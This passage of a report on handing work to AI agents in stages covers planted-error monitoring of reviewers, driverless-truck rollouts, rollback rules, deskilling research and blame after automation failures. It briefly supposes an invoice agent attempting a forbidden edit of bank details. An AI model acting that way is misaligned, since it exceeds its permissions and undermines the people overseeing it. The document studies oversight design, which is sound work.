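Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 hidden defects they failed to fix. A better interface can make this worse. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right with the redesigned interface than with the old one, though only 12 people took part. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

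Asking a reviewer how thoroughly she checked may be a little more useful, if the company compares her answers only with her own earlier ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 16 participants caught one defect and missed another. They rated their own thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, on tasks where they caught the defect.

Telling reviewers what they missed may help too. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of that experiment and 51% in the second half, after seeing the results of their earlier work. They also had more practice by then, so the feedback may not explain the whole improvement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else look at long unbroken runs of approvals. These ideas are reasonable, but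 neither group tested them.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people will try to score well on the measure once it affects them. If the clerk has to spend at least a minute on each payment, she can open it and let the time pass without checking it. If missing a planted error costs her a bonus, she may reject anything slightly unusual, which would delay money owed to suppliers. The company should therefore tell staff that it plants errors, keep the results out of pay decisions, and count the good payments that reviewers block as well as the bad ones they catch.

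## Moving the boundary in stages

Suppose the clerk has caught most of the planted errors for six months and the agent has made few real ones. Her manager now wants the agent to release some payments without her review. He has to decide which payments to start with, how much evidence he needs, and what would make him have her review those payments again. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas and Arizona, has faced much the same decisions since 2025.

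### How Aurora emptied the cab

Aurora started by hauling customers' freight with an operator supervising in the cab, and it still does so on new routes. It began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. By the end of June it had passed 20,000 driverless miles, according to Aurora (2025). The later mileages in the table come from Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and from FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*.

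| When | What changed | Driverless miles so far |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Driverless runs begin, and observers return to the cabs about two weeks later | – |
| July 2025 | Night driving | 20,000 (end of June) |
| October 2025 | 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso | 100,000 |
| Early 2026 | Rain, fog and heavy wind; routes between El Paso and Phoenix | 250,000 (January) |
| February 2026 | Supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo, and to customers' sites | – |
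| March 2026 | Aurora validates Dallas–Laredo for driverless trucks | 370,000 (April) |
| July 2026 | New trucks run without an observer | Nearly 440,000 (end of June) |

Aurora widened the operating conditions for its driverless trucks gradually, even though bad weather restricted them about 40% of the time in Texas in 2025.

Aurora returned to supervised runs for each new kind of place. While its trucks were running without drivers between Dallas and Houston, operators were supervising others on the way to Laredo. When the Laredo route was ready, supervised runs to Oklahoma City began. Aurora also supervises deliveries for Detmar, which hauls sand for oil wells along a 60-mile route in West Texas. About 48 of those miles are on an interstate much like the roads the trucks already use, but the other 12 miles and the yards at each end are different.

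The Laredo route took only six weeks to go from supervised runs to driverless validation. Aurora argues it can open routes quickly because US interstates are so alike. That is plausible for staying in lane and merging, but this route also passes through San Antonio, Austin and Waco. The best evidence would be how often operators had to intervene during those six weeks, but Aurora doesn't report that number in its letters.

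Aurora was similarly cautious with its new trucks. FleetOwner reports that Aurora completed a new safety case before running them without anyone at the wheel. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The trucks then started on the Dallas–Houston route, which Aurora knew best, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

A couple of weeks after Aurora's driverless launch in May 2025, Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked for observers in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). This moved the boundary back, but Aurora kept counting the trips as driverless, so nearly all of the 370,000 miles counted by April 2026 were probably driven with someone aboard. In July 2026, Paccar still had no plans to remove the observers. Volvo plans to begin driverless operations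 with Aurora's system in early 2027, and the new International trucks already run without an observer. The three manufacturers have set different boundaries for largely the same driving system.

### Kodiak's trucks and California's permits

Kodiak, a competitor, first ran trucks without drivers at industrial sites and is now turning to highways. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company's safety case for driverless long-haul trucks was 93% complete in September 2026, with a launch due by the end of the year. That figure measures how much of the safety argument is finished, and the remaining 7% could be the hardest part.

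Kodiak removed operators early in an easier place, while Aurora kept them aboard in harder places until it had more evidence. Kodiak's approach gives a company early experience running a truck with nobody aboard, but the company can't learn at a quiet site how the truck merges into fast traffic. A company with an invoice agent could use both approaches by letting the agent file paperwork unsupervised from the first week while a clerk approves every payment.

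California decides when a company may move to the next stage. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that the state has begun to permit tests of heavy autonomous trucks, and that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to get approval. Companies have to start with a driver in the cab. Aurora applied for this stage after hundreds of thousands of driverless miles in other states (Aurora, 2026). The state therefore gets its own evidence, but companies like Aurora have to repeat some of the work.

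The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, are suing California's Department of Motor Vehicles over the rules. Whatever the court decides, a permit based on how well a truck drives doesn't address what should happen to the people who drive trucks now. In an office, this conflict can also distort the evidence of how well an agent performs. A clerk who expects to lose her job when the agent passes has a reason to judge it harshly, and a manager who wants the savings has a reason to be lenient. Someone with no stake in the result should settle disputed cases.

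### What drivers did besides driving

BriefTea's *US Clears Cab Beacons for Self-Driving Trucks* explains that when a truck breaks down on a US highway, the driver has ten minutes to set out warning triangles. A self-driving truck with an empty cab has no one on board to do this.

In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of roadside warnings. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2024) refused in December 2024. The exemption would have covered "other similarly situated companies" and any arrangement of beacons "of similar effectiveness". The regulator wanted more data but left open the possibility of a new application, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*.

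Five months after starting its driverless service, Aurora announced a waiver that let its trucks use flashing beacons instead of warning triangles, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company* (2025). Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption for Level 4 trucks. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) asked for public comment in April, and the agency granted the exemption in October 2026. A group representing owner-operators questioned whether the beacons were safe enough, according to Garner-Bunch's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026). A beacon can start flashing as soon as the truck stops, but a triangle stands farther back and can warn drivers before they reach the truck.

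It took about three years to find a lasting replacement for a job that takes a driver a few minutes. Other jobs remain. If a tyre bursts, Aurora sends a member of staff to the truck, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). Hub workers can inspect a truck before it leaves, but long trips also involve refuelling and weigh stations. When Aurora wrote to investors in May 2026, a year after its first driverless runs, it had only recently begun supervised tests of both.

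The clerk who matches invoices probably does similar work that isn't listed among the workflow's steps. She may notice that a delivery arrived damaged, warn purchasing that a supplier's prices are creeping up, or phone a small firm that has forgotten to send its bill. Before the agent takes over, she could spend two weeks writing down everything she does while matching, including favours for colleagues. The company can then assign each job to someone or decide it no longer needs doing.

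### How much a clean record shows

By April 2026, Aurora had recorded 370,000 driverless miles without a collision that it attributed to its system. A clean record this short is still compatible with a fairly high crash rate.

Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is then:

P(no crashes) = e^(−λn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996 ÷ n, or roughly 3/n. For 370,000 miles, the bound is one crash every 123,000 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean record alone doesn't rule out any rate below the bound. Even with 440,000 crash-free miles, the bound falls only to one crash every 147,000 miles.

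If human truck drivers had one comparable crash every 500,000 miles, a round figure chosen for illustration, they would have a 48% chance of driving 370,000 miles without one. Aurora's record would therefore be unsurprising even if its trucks were only as safe as human drivers.

The table shows how many clean miles it would take to be 95% confident that the trucks crash less often than people do, for three assumed human crash rates. The last column assumes 200 trucks, about the number Aurora planned to have running by the end of 2026, each covering 4,000 miles a week. Its trucks for one customer, Werner, already cover slightly more than that.

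| Assumed human rate | Clean miles needed | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| One crash every 500,000 miles | 1.5 million | Under two weeks |
| One every 5 million miles | 15 million | About 19 weeks |
| One every 50 million miles | 150 million | About 3.6 years |

A larger fleet would soon gather useful evidence about common crashes, but evidence about the rarest and worst ones would come only after large numbers of trucks had been on the road for years. Waymo's analysis of injury crashes covered more than 270 million driverless miles, over 600 times Aurora's total by June 2026. Waymo found 82% fewer such crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

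Counting only "attributed" collisions can also leave out crashes that the truck helped cause. If a driverless truck brakes hard for no good reason and a car hits it from behind, an investigator may blame the car's driver, and the crash would not be counted. If there had been two such crashes in the 370,000 miles, the upper bound on the rate of all crashes would be about one every 59,000 miles. A fair comparison would include every crash for both driverless trucks and human drivers, or apply the same test of blame to both.

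The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. If only 20,000 of the miles had been in heavy rain, the bound for heavy rain would be one crash every 6,700 miles. Supervision should therefore return when conditions change, because the system has almost no record in the new conditions. Aurora's supervised miles can help, and they make up most of the more than 5.3 million commercial miles it had driven by April. But operators may have prevented crashes during those miles, so their interventions matter as much as the crashes, as do any interventions by observers on the "driverless" trips.

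### When Waymo moved the boundary back

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, according to Fortune.

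Much of the business could therefore continue. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week and completed about 1.5 million in California alone in September. A company that can only switch its whole system on or off has more reason to put off a rollback. Waymo could withdraw from freeways alone because it already treated them as a separate part of its operating conditions.

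Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided, so a rollback rule based only on crashes would not have triggered. But the cars had ignored a closure and tried to pass police officers, which was enough reason to stop. For the invoice agent, the equivalent might be an attempt to edit bank details, which the payment tool blocks. No money is lost, but the agent has tried to do something it must never do, and the company should find out why before the agent makes more payments.

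Waymo's nationwide pause also went further than California's order. That makes sense if the cars use the same software everywhere, because a construction closure in Arizona could cause the same mistake. Likewise, if an agent misreads one supplier's new invoice layout, the company should check whether other suppliers use the same template before it limits the rollback to that one.

### Four stages for an invoice agent

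An office could introduce the invoice agent in stages like the trucks', starting with an extra stage that a truck on a public road can't have. In that stage, the clerk pays the invoices as usual, and the agent only records what it would have done. She shouldn't see its answers before she decides, or she may simply agree with them.

The figures in the table are illustrative. They assume about 100 invoices a day.

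| Stage | Evidence needed to start | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent runs alongside the clerk | It has processed 500 old invoices, including known duplicates and frauds, and cannot reach the bank | In 500 new invoices, it makes no bank account errors and no more than ten others | It gets a bank account wrong: fix the cause and restart the count |
| 2. Clerk approves every action | Stage 1 is complete, and the payment tool blocks unapproved payments in tests | In 1,000 invoices, checks on matching and coding find no costly error that the payment check would miss | The agent acts without approval: return to stage 1 |
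| 3. Clerk approves payments only | Stage 2 is complete, and she catches at least 70% of planted errors | 375 payments of one low-risk type show no errors | A matching error leads to a wrong payment: return that type of invoice to stage 2 |
| 4. Clerk reviews a sample | The tool enforces limits on that type of payment, and someone is available to resume full checks | Other types of payment may follow once they have their own evidence | The sample contains a wrong payment, or the agent attempts a forbidden action: return to stage 3 |

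The first stage allows some errors because the clerk will still check everything in the second stage. Later stages need stronger evidence because they have fewer checks. The move from stage 3 to stage 4 matters most because most payments will then go out without anyone looking at them.

The low-risk type might be payments of up to £500 to suppliers whose bank account hasn't changed for a year, with a matching order and delivery record. The £500 limit does a lot of the work here. With the £4 check and 70% catch rate from the earlier cost test, capping the loss at £500 raises the break-even error rate from 1 in 350 to:

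p = £4 ÷ (0.7 × £500) = 1.14%, or about 1 in 88

By the 3/n rule, showing that errors are rarer than this takes 3 ÷ (0.7 × 0.0114), or about 375 payments with no errors found. Without the limit, it would take about 1,500. The limit also caps the loss from each payment, and the weekly limit for each supplier should still apply.

At 50 such payments a day, the clerk would reach 375 in less than two weeks. But a duplicate may not appear until the supplier sends its monthly statement, so the company should count a payment as correct only once it matches the statement. The company should also wait until the record includes a month-end, when unusual invoices are more common.

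In the fourth stage, the clerk might check 100 of the 1,000 low-risk payments each month, chosen at random, which would save about £3,600 of her time. If 5% of payments started going wrong, she would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error in that month's sample. If only 1% went wrong, her chance would be about 50%. She would find a serious problem sooner by checking 25 a week than by checking 100 at the end of the month.

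Going back to stage 3 after a single error is worth the cost, though it may seem excessive. If the agent's true error rate were only 1 in 500, this rule would still trigger in about 13% of months, or once or twice a year. Each return would mean checking at least another 375 payments, at a cost of at least £1,500. That is small compared with annual savings of about £43,000, and it gives the company a chance to find the cause of the error.

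If the clerk, rather than the agent, has started missing errors, the company should slow the agent down or bring in another reviewer until her catch rate recovers. Going back to the second stage would be the wrong response because it would give her even more to check.

Each stage should apply to a type of work, not to the agent as a whole. When the company starts paying suppliers in euros, the agent should first process those invoices alongside the clerk, while small sterling payments stay at the fourth stage. A new model behind the agent is more like Aurora's new truck. The new model should process the old invoices again, run alongside the clerk for a short time, and then return to the third stage, starting with suppliers whose invoices the company knows well.

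Someone also has to be available to take the work back. Checking 1,000 payments a month at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, about one full-time job. If the clerk has moved to another department, the company needs to be able to recall her within a day or hold payments until she returns.

### When nobody decides to move it

A boundary can also move without anyone choosing to move it. Programmers tend to approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience, and the clerk may similarly review less while still clicking every button. If she approves each payment four seconds after it appears, the company is officially at the third stage but is letting payments through almost unchecked, without the random sample that the fourth stage would provide.

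Changes to settings can also give the agent more autonomy without looking like a decision to do so. For example, a manager raises the £500 limit to £5,000 to clear a backlog in December, and by March everyone has forgotten that the increase was temporary. Or an IT team connects the agent to a new purchasing system, which lets it create the orders it uses to justify payments.

Deadlines create a different kind of pressure, because a public target makes it harder to report that the evidence isn't ready. Aurora told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to validate the Laredo route that quarter, and it validated the route at the end of March. That doesn't show that Aurora cut corners. An office can create the same pressure by scheduling the clerk's contract to end on the day the fourth stage should begin. If the agent then fails its test, the manager has to admit that the plan was wrong and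 find someone to do the clerk's job.

The company can guard against this by naming one person who must approve every change to the boundary and record the evidence for it. Temporary limits should expire automatically. Once a month, the approver should compare the written rules with the logs to see which payments went out without approval, how long reviews took, and which limits or permissions changed. If the agent is doing more than the rules allow, the company should restore the old boundary before deciding whether the evidence supports the new one.

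## Keeping the skills people need to take over

People can take work back from an agent only if someone still knows how to do it. If the agent has done the work well for two years, they will have had little chance to practise.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers of industrial plants automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. A failure usually means that the plant is behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than on a normal day. But she no longer gets to practise by running the plant on normal days.

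Bainbridge writes that experienced operators can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or her own adjustment was wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

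She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Never acquiring a skill is a different problem from losing one. A clerk who matched invoices for ten years may get rusty, but some practice should bring much of her skill back. Someone hired after the agent was introduced would have to learn the work from scratch.

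*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument, supported by a few studies of operators. Researchers have since tested parts of it on pilots, doctors and programmers.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon in early training, but none still practised it.

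The pilots had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well. When they flew an arrival using only the basic instruments, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. They did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. Without the navigation computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway with no significant errors. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach.

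Casner and colleagues also switched off the warning system and made some instruments fail. All 16 pilots noticed a faulty altimeter, but only 11 checked it against the others, and 12 drifted from their altitude.

The researchers had no comparison group and no record of how well these pilots flew before they used automation, so the study shows which skills were weak but not whether automation weakened them. Pilots who reported more mind-wandering in the simulator made more navigation errors, which may mean that paying close attention to the automation helps preserve skills. But people whose minds wander easily might make more errors anyway.

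*Flying the Needles* (2016) compared how precisely 126 randomly selected pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that 30 airline pilots performed basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

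The results may be compatible, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured how far pilots drifted from the ideal path. Pilots may lose precision well before they make serious mistakes. But *Flying the Needles* compared existing groups of long-haul and short-haul pilots, who may differ in ways other than practice.

### Doctors who went back to working without AI

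During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced AI to help detect adenomas. From then on, doctors had AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

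The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians perform worse without AI after using it. It also listed other possible explanations for the drop, including changes in patients and seasonal variation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming the drop on AI alone, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

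Something besides the doctors' skill may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. AI usually raises detection in trials, yet detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it.

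Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI, which would be closer to a lapse of attention than a lost skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

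| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last periods, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. A moderate loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, which in relative terms is nearly as large as the Polish one.

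Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once people work entirely without AI. This is plausible but unproven, because the studies also used different AI systems and measured detection differently.

### People who learn with AI from the start

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

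Anthropic reported that in its experiment, participants who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who did not. The largest gap was in finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group also did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

Because access to AI was assigned at random, this is good evidence that AI caused the difference. But the experiment covered one session, with a quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice. It also tested a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, rather than an agent that does the whole job.

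How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Programmers who asked for explanations or worked through the concepts averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach, while those who left most of the writing or debugging to the AI averaged between 24% and 39%. But people chose their own approach, so those who understood more to begin with may have asked better questions.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores.

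AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students with access to AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test without it. A smaller gain remained a week later. There was still a gain after excluding students who broke the test rules. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. That comparison covered only six doctors, so one or two unusually good trainees could account for the result.

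Studies that let people decide whether to use AI are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The people who asked may have been worse at puzzles already. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site and linked signs of reliance on AI to slower progress, but not among users on the rosters of elite contests.

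The strongest evidence is about people learning something new, and it suggests that AI does the most harm when it gives them the answer. The evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from studies without random assignment. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in a random order.

### What each handoff point leaves people to practise

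None of these studies compared handoff points directly. The table combines their results with what people would do under each arrangement.

| Where control passes | What people still practise | What they stop practising | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a transfer hub | Local driving, every day | Highway driving | Inferred |
| When the system asks for help | Rare and difficult cases | Routine work | Partly tested: pilots with less recent practice flew less precisely |
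| At an approval step | Judging finished work | Doing the work | Inferred, with some support from trials on learners |

Hubs seem best for preserving skills, because local drivers do a complete piece of real driving every day, but few drivers may be left to do it. Using a 2017 US government survey of freight shipments, researchers estimated that hubs could affect 10% of long-haul working hours if driverless trucks ran only in the southern states where companies were testing them, and 94% if they ran everywhere and in all weather.

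More local work is unlikely to make up for this. Most of the hours in a long trip are on the highway, so each extra load adds little local driving. The researchers estimated that even a 50% rise in demand for trucking would offset only about 5% of the hours at risk. The few drivers they interviewed mostly found short-haul work unattractive. Companies often pay by the mile, and on shorter trips drivers spend more of their time waiting, often without pay. The new jobs would also be near cities, while many older drivers live in rural areas.

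The 94% figure somewhat overstates the loss of driving practice, because the researchers counted the ten-hour rest breaks on long trips as working hours. Still, most highway practice would disappear, and companies may need drivers who have had it when bad weather stops driverless trucks. If a company kept a few highway drivers for such days, they would get most of their practice in bad weather, which is very close to the situation Bainbridge described.

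A clerk at an approval step still makes judgements, but she doesn't search for the purchase order or work out why two figures differ. She may also get little feedback unless the company tells her which planted errors she missed.

### How often a clerk would see an unusual invoice

Suppose the company receives 100 invoices a day, or 25,000 in a year of 250 working days. The agent escalates 1% of them, and four clerks share the escalations equally. Each clerk then handles:

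25,000 × 0.01 ÷ 4 = 62.5 unusual invoices a year

Each clerk sees a little more than one unusual invoice a week, but that practice is spread across different kinds. If there are ten equally common kinds, such as changed bank accounts, duplicates and disputed prices, each clerk sees each kind only about six times a year.

The gaps between cases of the same kind would also be uneven. If cases arrive at random, a clerk has about a one-in-eight chance of seeing none of a particular kind in a given four months. Casner and colleagues cite research in which pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying. Nobody knows whether clerks forget at the same rate, but the pilot research suggests that gaps this long could weaken their skills.

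If the agent improves and escalates only 0.1% of invoices, each clerk will see a particular kind of escalation about once every 19 months. As Bainbridge noted, the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The company could send every escalation to one clerk, who would then see each kind 25 times a year at the 1% rate. She would stay in practice, but the other three would not, so the company would have no practiced replacement when she was ill or left. Splitting the escalations between two clerks might be a sensible compromise.

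### Ways to stay in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. *Flying the Needles* found that recent flying was the best predictor of performance, which supports regular practice, but neither work tested a practice schedule. The four clerks could share five randomly chosen invoices a day and process them without the agent. At ten minutes and £4 per invoice, this would cost about £5,000 a year.

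This would keep up their matching skills but give them little practice with unusual cases. If only 1% of invoices are unusual, a random sample of five a day would include one about every 20 working days, and each clerk would see one about every 80.

People also need to feel safe practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering alerts in the airline's flight monitoring. Similarly, a clerk whose manager counts her errors will prefer to leave the work to the agent. The company could have the agent check her manual work before any payment goes out, and could keep the results out of pay decisions, as with planted errors.

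Rotation means moving people between work with AI and work without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, and *Flying the Needles* suggests something similar for pilots, such as moving more often between long-haul and short-haul routes. Neither tested whether rotation preserves skills. Doctors in the Polish clinics already alternated between days with and without AI, yet their detection rate without it fell. If that drop was real, switching every few days may not be enough. The Norwegian results leave open whether longer periods without AI would work better, so a company might try a month at a time.

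Simulation lets people practise situations that rarely occur. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that fast reactions needed a realistic one. Clerks don't need fast reactions, so old invoices shown on the normal payment screen would be enough. Practising five unusual cases a month, at 20 minutes each, would nearly double each clerk's yearly total of 62. For four clerks, this would cost about £1,900 a year, much less than the daily manual work.

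Practice cases need to vary. Seven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suggest that the training may have been limited to a few familiar faults. This is weak evidence because there were so few pilots, but it agrees with Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Clerks could practise verifying any surprising claim from a supplier, in addition to studying past frauds. Most pilots in the survey that Halldale reports also thought that simulators alone were not enough.

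Another option is to ask for the clerk's answer before showing her the agent's, as when the agent first runs alongside her. This keeps her from simply agreeing with the agent and makes her do the reasoning herself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it based on earlier research, but did not test it on people who supervise agents. The results for hints in Bastani and colleagues' trial are probably the closest randomised evidence that doing the reasoning oneself protects later performance, though the participants were students learning mathematics.

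This method takes time. Mitchell and colleagues also note that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. The method would also conflict with an escalation message that opens with "do not release this payment", which the clerk needs to see immediately. The company could use it for practice cases and a small share of routine payments.

New clerks need more than occasional practice. They could match invoices by hand for their first few months. The agent could explain unfamiliar documents and offer hints, but give its own answer only after they have tried. The trials with students suggest this would be better than banning the agent or letting it do the work, although nobody has tested it in an accounts office.

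### Skills the company can let go

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search. They expect such low-level knowledge to matter less than understanding how a system fits together. Mitchell and colleagues consider a broader objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise.

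Good design can also remove the need for a skill. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If the invoice agent can safely stop halfway through a payment run, nobody has to know how to rescue the run within minutes. She argued that the response must be automatic when a failure leaves only seconds to act, and that nobody should build the plant if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

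For each remaining skill, the company can compare how long the work could wait with how long it would take to relearn the skill or hire someone who has it. It should also keep any skill that people use to check the agent, even if they no longer use it to do the work. The table applies this to the clerks.

| Skill | If the agent failed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Typing payments into the bank's website | Anyone could relearn it in an hour | Let it go, but keep written instructions |
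| Assigning budget codes | Coding could wait, and errors are cheap to correct | Keep two people in practice to review the monthly sample |
| Matching invoices to orders and deliveries | Clerks would have to resume within a day | Keep every clerk in practice |
| Recognising a suspicious change of bank account | A mistake could lose the whole payment | Keep every clerk in practice with varied cases |

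The company can test these decisions by switching the agent off for a day every few months. At ten minutes per invoice, 100 invoices take each of the four clerks a little over four hours. If the clerks have slowed to 20 minutes per invoice, the same work takes each of them more than eight hours, so they can't finish it in an eight-hour day. The company would then know, before an actual failure, that it needs more practice or more staff.

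## Who answers for what on each side of a handoff

Suppose a clerk follows good practice but approves a payment that goes to a fraudster. Her name is on the approval, so her manager will probably question her first. But the agent prepared the payment, a developer decided what she saw on the screen, and the manager decided how many payments she had to check that day. Either the developer or the manager may have had more influence over the result than she did.

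### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is named for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system in a similar way, because people conclude that the fault was the operator's and that the technology was sound.

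One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so they inferred it from another, misleading reading and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The accident had started with a clogged pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Early news coverage mostly blamed human error by the operators.

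Blame doesn't always fall on the human operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while displaying to its operators that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks timing helped, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A wrong payment may also come to light slowly, which should leave time for a proper investigation, but the investigators will start with an approval that has the clerk's name on it.

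Elish writes about how people perceive blame, not about legal liability. Elish chose the cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often people blame operators unfairly.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

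| Seconds before impact | The car's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification and discards her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about a second before impact |
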